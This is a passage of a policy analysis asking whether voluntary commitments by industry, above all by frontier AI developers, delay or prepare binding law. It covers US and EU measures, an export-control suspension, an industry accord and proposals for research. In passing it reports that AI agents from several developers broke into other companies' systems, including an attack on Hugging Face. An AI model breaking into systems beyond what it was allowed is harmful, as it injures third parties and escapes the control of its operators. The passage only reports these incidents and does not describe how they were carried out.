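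Where legislators could define a forbidden result, they have also gone beyond requiring companies to try to avoid it. Under EU deforestation rules, companies may sell products such as cocoa, coffee and timber only if the products were legally produced on land that has not been deforested since 31 December 2020. The Bundestag's *Neuregelung des Rechts über entwaldungsfreie Produkte debattiert* (2026) describes a German bill to enforce these rules. Companies would have to gather information, assess and reduce the risk, and submit a due diligence statement. Deliberately selling products that broke the rules could bring up to five years in prison.

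Satellite images can show whether a forest has been cleared, but it is much harder to check whether every worker in a supply chain is free. Governments still need not leave the matter to companies. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and importers must provide clear and convincing evidence to the contrary before customs officers release them. Importers therefore bear the burden of proof before sale, as licence applicants do. American rivalry with China helped the law pass, so similar measures against countries that are less distrusted may be harder to enact.

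### Judging the path not taken

Whether voluntary diligence does more good than harm depends on what governments would have done without it. Suppose a strict law would cut some yearly harm by 50 per cent and would take effect in ten years, while a voluntary standard would cut the harm by 5 per cent until then. Over 20 years, the standard does more good than harm only if it delays the law by less than about 13 months. If the law arrives on time but cuts the harm by only 45 per cent because it copies the standard, the standard's entire benefit is cancelled out. If the standard brings the law forward, the public benefits from both the standard and the earlier law.

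To apply this reasoning to the American chemical industry, a researcher would have to estimate what Congress would have passed in 1990 if Responsible Care had not existed. Earlier drafts of the bill could show which requirements legislators dropped, and records of meetings could show whether they did so because of the programme. The trade association's internal papers might reveal which laws it expected to avoid. Comparing otherwise similar countries or states whose industries adopted the programme at different times would give stronger evidence, but this would be difficult because Bhopal affected policy everywhere and the programme spread quickly.

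In supply chains, the 2003 Norms failed, so governments probably would not have accepted a similar treaty in 2011. More plausibly, several countries would have passed narrower laws after Rana Plaza, perhaps making retailers liable for unsafe factories. Some of those laws might have been stricter than today's diligence laws, but without shared definitions they might also have been harder to pass. Researchers could ask the legislators who drafted the French and German laws which alternatives they rejected, but they might not know how they would have acted without the Guiding Principles.

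## From voluntary commitments to law on frontier AI

AI developers made their first joint commitments in 2023, so the history of turning them into law is short, and most of the documents are public.

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models before release with help from outside experts, protect the weights from theft, share what they learned about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

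In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The companies had promised to run such tests, but not to give the government every result. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Some voluntary testing continued, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give a federal testing institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not make the results public or include every frontier developer.

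At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model below that level. This is the closest any joint industry promise has come to a duty to stop, although each company set its own level and judged its own models. Some signatories missed the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a full account of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

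### Which promises became law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before companies made these commitments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties, but the final Act included binding duties. The EU's later code of practice sets out how to meet those duties, using much the same steps as the Seoul commitments, including the promise not to proceed above a stated level of risk. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds both companies anyway.

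American states took longer to legislate and required less of developers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should lead. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and he also mentioned guidance that the federal testing institute was developing.

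Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which made the companies' own safety frameworks a legal duty but left out the release ban and the audits. The legislature noted in the text that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it formalised existing practice. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

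| What companies had promised | Law that took it over | Duty the law added |
|---|---|---|
| To test models before release (2023) | Executive Order 14110, until January 2025; EU AI Act | Giving the government information about the tests |
| To involve outside experts in testing (2023) | Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit |
| To publish a safety framework (2024) | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | Following it on pain of penalties, and reporting incidents by a deadline |
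| To stop if a model exceeds the company's own risk limit (2024) | EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Reporting to the AI Office; no American state imposes the promise itself |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that writes a promise to stop into its framework must keep it, but it may revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, SB 53 could require the company to explain the change but not to keep the pledge.

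### Executive Order 14409

Federal policy changed after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first offered it only to selected partners. President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, attributes the postponement to concern about American competitiveness.

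Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the government develops a secret benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording leaves agencies' existing powers in place and does not stop Congress from creating a licence.

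The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, warned that major developers could decline to take part, and that the criteria could be too narrow and the review too short. Since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, the model in the pathogen case might not qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). In early August the White House went through the finished voluntary framework with those three companies and Meta (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

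Anthropic also wanted more than the order provided. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He modelled his proposal on aviation. The Decoder reports that he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw AI models that posed an unacceptable risk, and an example of such a power followed within two days.

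### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around a safeguard. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

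On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports from his letter that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

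The government had therefore used a veto without a licensing standard. An applicant for a reactor licence knows roughly what it must prove, and can challenge a refusal in court on the basis of published reasons. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the veto, and because officials never published a test for the models to pass, outsiders cannot judge whether 18 days was too long or too short. Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. The directive, as written, applied to a French hospital but not to an American criminal, although a trick that defeats a safeguard works for anyone who types it in.

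The directive had the advantage of speed. Writing rules first would have taken months, and a serious flaw in a widely available model may cause harm sooner than that. But using a power without explanation invites suspicion. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. There is no public evidence that this dispute led to the directive, but no published reasoning rules it out. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

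The suspension also makes the June order look less voluntary. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen officials shut down a competitor's best products. Peer inspection of American reactors likewise worked partly because a regulator could close a plant, but the nuclear regulator has to use that power under a statute and published rules.

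### The September accord and the companies' own proposals

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on 29 September, after AI agents from several developers had broken into other companies' systems. Under the accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process.

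The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. It specifies more clearly than the 2023 commitments who inside a company answers for safety. But its four layers do not include a level of risk at which a company must stop, which makes it weaker than the Seoul commitments on the point that matters most for a catastrophe. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls that work as designed but are far too weak.

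Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-regulation". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Yet the signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord can therefore be read as an attempt to prevent legislation or as a first draft of it.

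By then OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported on 9 September. Anthropic's own proposals changed considerably between June and October. In June it wanted an agency with the power to block unacceptable models. The draft bill it circulated in October would have let the government act only against an imminent danger and only through a federal judge. Baker Botts adds that the bill would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals, but that is hard to reconcile with its narrower power to block.

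On 30 November the company's chief executive proposed a law that went much further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a way to control the pace of development generally. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), reports that the authorities could block training as well as deployment under some conditions. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm.

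To control the pace of AI development, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but preferred blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). He argued that this would reward companies for making models safer instead of slowing everyone down. Blocking models this way would also require reliable measurements of capability and safety, which nobody yet has for the most capable models.

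The speed limit offers a rare comparison between what a company wants the law to require and what it will do alone. Amodei proposed that a much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before anyone uses it to improve future models. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. These steps slow the company down, but they are smaller than the ones it wants the law to impose on everybody. A company that feared losing ground to rivals would behave this way, and Amodei argues that a single company breaking its commitments is enough to endanger the public.

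Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, replied that blog posts were nice but "Laws are better" (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams, 2026).

### The November elections and federal pre-emption

Congress has been more divided over federal pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, than over the content of the safety rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Commerce Department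 to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous.

None of those attempts would have set federal safety duties for frontier developers. In a June 2026 discussion draft, the basis for the later FRONTIER Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed compulsory frameworks and audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. The audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among its opponents.

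Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that because a developer usually builds one model for the whole country, the strictest state's rules would in effect shape the model used everywhere, and that complying with 50 sets of rules would be expensive. Opponents such as Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, point to the states' record. He told MeriTalk (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*) that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled. A federal minimum that lets states go further would keep that backstop but lose most of the uniformity.

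The elections of 3 November strengthened the opponents. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and raised their number of state governors to 30, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

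AI was clearly an issue in the campaign. One exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which worry people because of electricity bills, water and land. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll therefore does not show how many voters want an official to be able to refuse the release of a model.

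Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats would need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster. The president can still veto what Congress passes, and to override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

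### How well each explanation fits

The most direct evidence that voluntary action delays AI law is that companies have offered it in exchange for weaker rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed giving developers relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. That August it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU code. The company was openly asking for voluntary commitments to replace state law. California did not accept the offer in that form, so the request shows what OpenAI wanted but not that the approach worked.

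Lobbying records also show that a company can support regulation in public while resisting particular rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents *Time* obtained in 2023. Its reported spending on US federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

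This money is evidence of influence, but only weak evidence that voluntary commitments forestall law, because donations can defeat a law that voters still want whether or not companies have made commitments. Executive Order 14409 is a weaker example for the same reason. Technology leaders seem to have persuaded the president to narrow it, but he already opposed binding rules, so the likely alternative to voluntary testing was no testing. Voters have not become complacent either. Hendrix cites a 2026 survey, taken three years after the first commitments, in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

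There is better evidence that the commitments prepared the way for law. The frameworks promised in Seoul reappear in the EU code, in SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act, which reused much of the state laws' language. The federal testing institute began with voluntary agreements, and the June 2026 draft would have established it in statute with $100 million a year. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, told Saxena that large developers as well as safety advocates now support disclosure and outside auditing. Without the earlier frameworks, legislators would have had to invent the central duty and defend it against the objection that no company could carry it out.

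But the American laws adopted the duties to write, publish and report, which companies had already accepted, and not the Seoul promise to hold a model back. Both SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE included release bans, which governors rejected or removed after companies objected. The voluntary commitments may have made this easier by giving governors a respectable alternative that the industry already accepted. If so, they helped delay stricter rules even where a law passed, and that kind of delay is harder to notice than the failure of a bill.

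Perhaps incidents and elections changed the law, and the commitments hardly mattered. Much of 2026 fits this explanation. The June order followed Mythos, the accord followed a summer of break-ins, and the revision of the FRONTIER Act followed an election. Incidents may also have produced the voluntary commitments, in which case the accord and the bills have a common cause and neither led to the other. NDTV Profit reports that the leaders signed the accord while the industry was under scrutiny for the break-ins.

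However, this explanation fits events before 2026 less well. The EU and California both legislated without a disaster. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June, five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it already provided for frameworks, audits and incident reports. Most likely, incidents and elections largely determined when American politicians acted, while the commitments shaped what they proposed, including the absence of a power to refuse approval.

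### What would settle it

Researchers could start with the drafting files of the two governors' offices. If the files showed that officials replaced the release bans because companies already had frameworks, that would be strong evidence that the commitments forestalled stricter law. If officials cited only the cost to local industry or the threat of companies leaving, lobbying alone would explain the change. Companies' internal papers could show whether they signed the 2026 accord to avoid a particular bill. Congressional investigators may be able to demand those papers starting in January.

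The effect on voters is easier to test. A survey could describe the September accord to half its respondents, chosen at random, and then ask everyone whether they support licensing. If support without the description were 65 per cent, about 1,500 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall of five points. A third group could read the same description and be told that the accord has no penalties. If support recovered in that group, people had overestimated what the accord does, as they did with green electricity and the carbon tax. The same design would work on legislators' staff, though recruiting enough of them would be harder.

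With more cases, researchers could use timing to separate the effect of incidents on legislation from the effect of voluntary commitments. They could count new sponsors of safety bills, in Congress and in the states, in the weeks after each incident and each voluntary agreement. The number should rise after incidents if incidents drive legislation, and fall after agreements if agreements forestall it. In 2026 the incidents, the accord and the election came within four months of one another, so researchers cannot separate their effects using that year alone.

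The coming debate in Congress will at least show which duties the companies accept. Most of them already publish a framework, so their support for a duty to publish one is weak evidence that they want binding law. It would be stronger evidence if they supported a bill that let an official refuse a release on published grounds, before any danger was imminent, and kept supporting it when one of their own models was the next to be reviewed.
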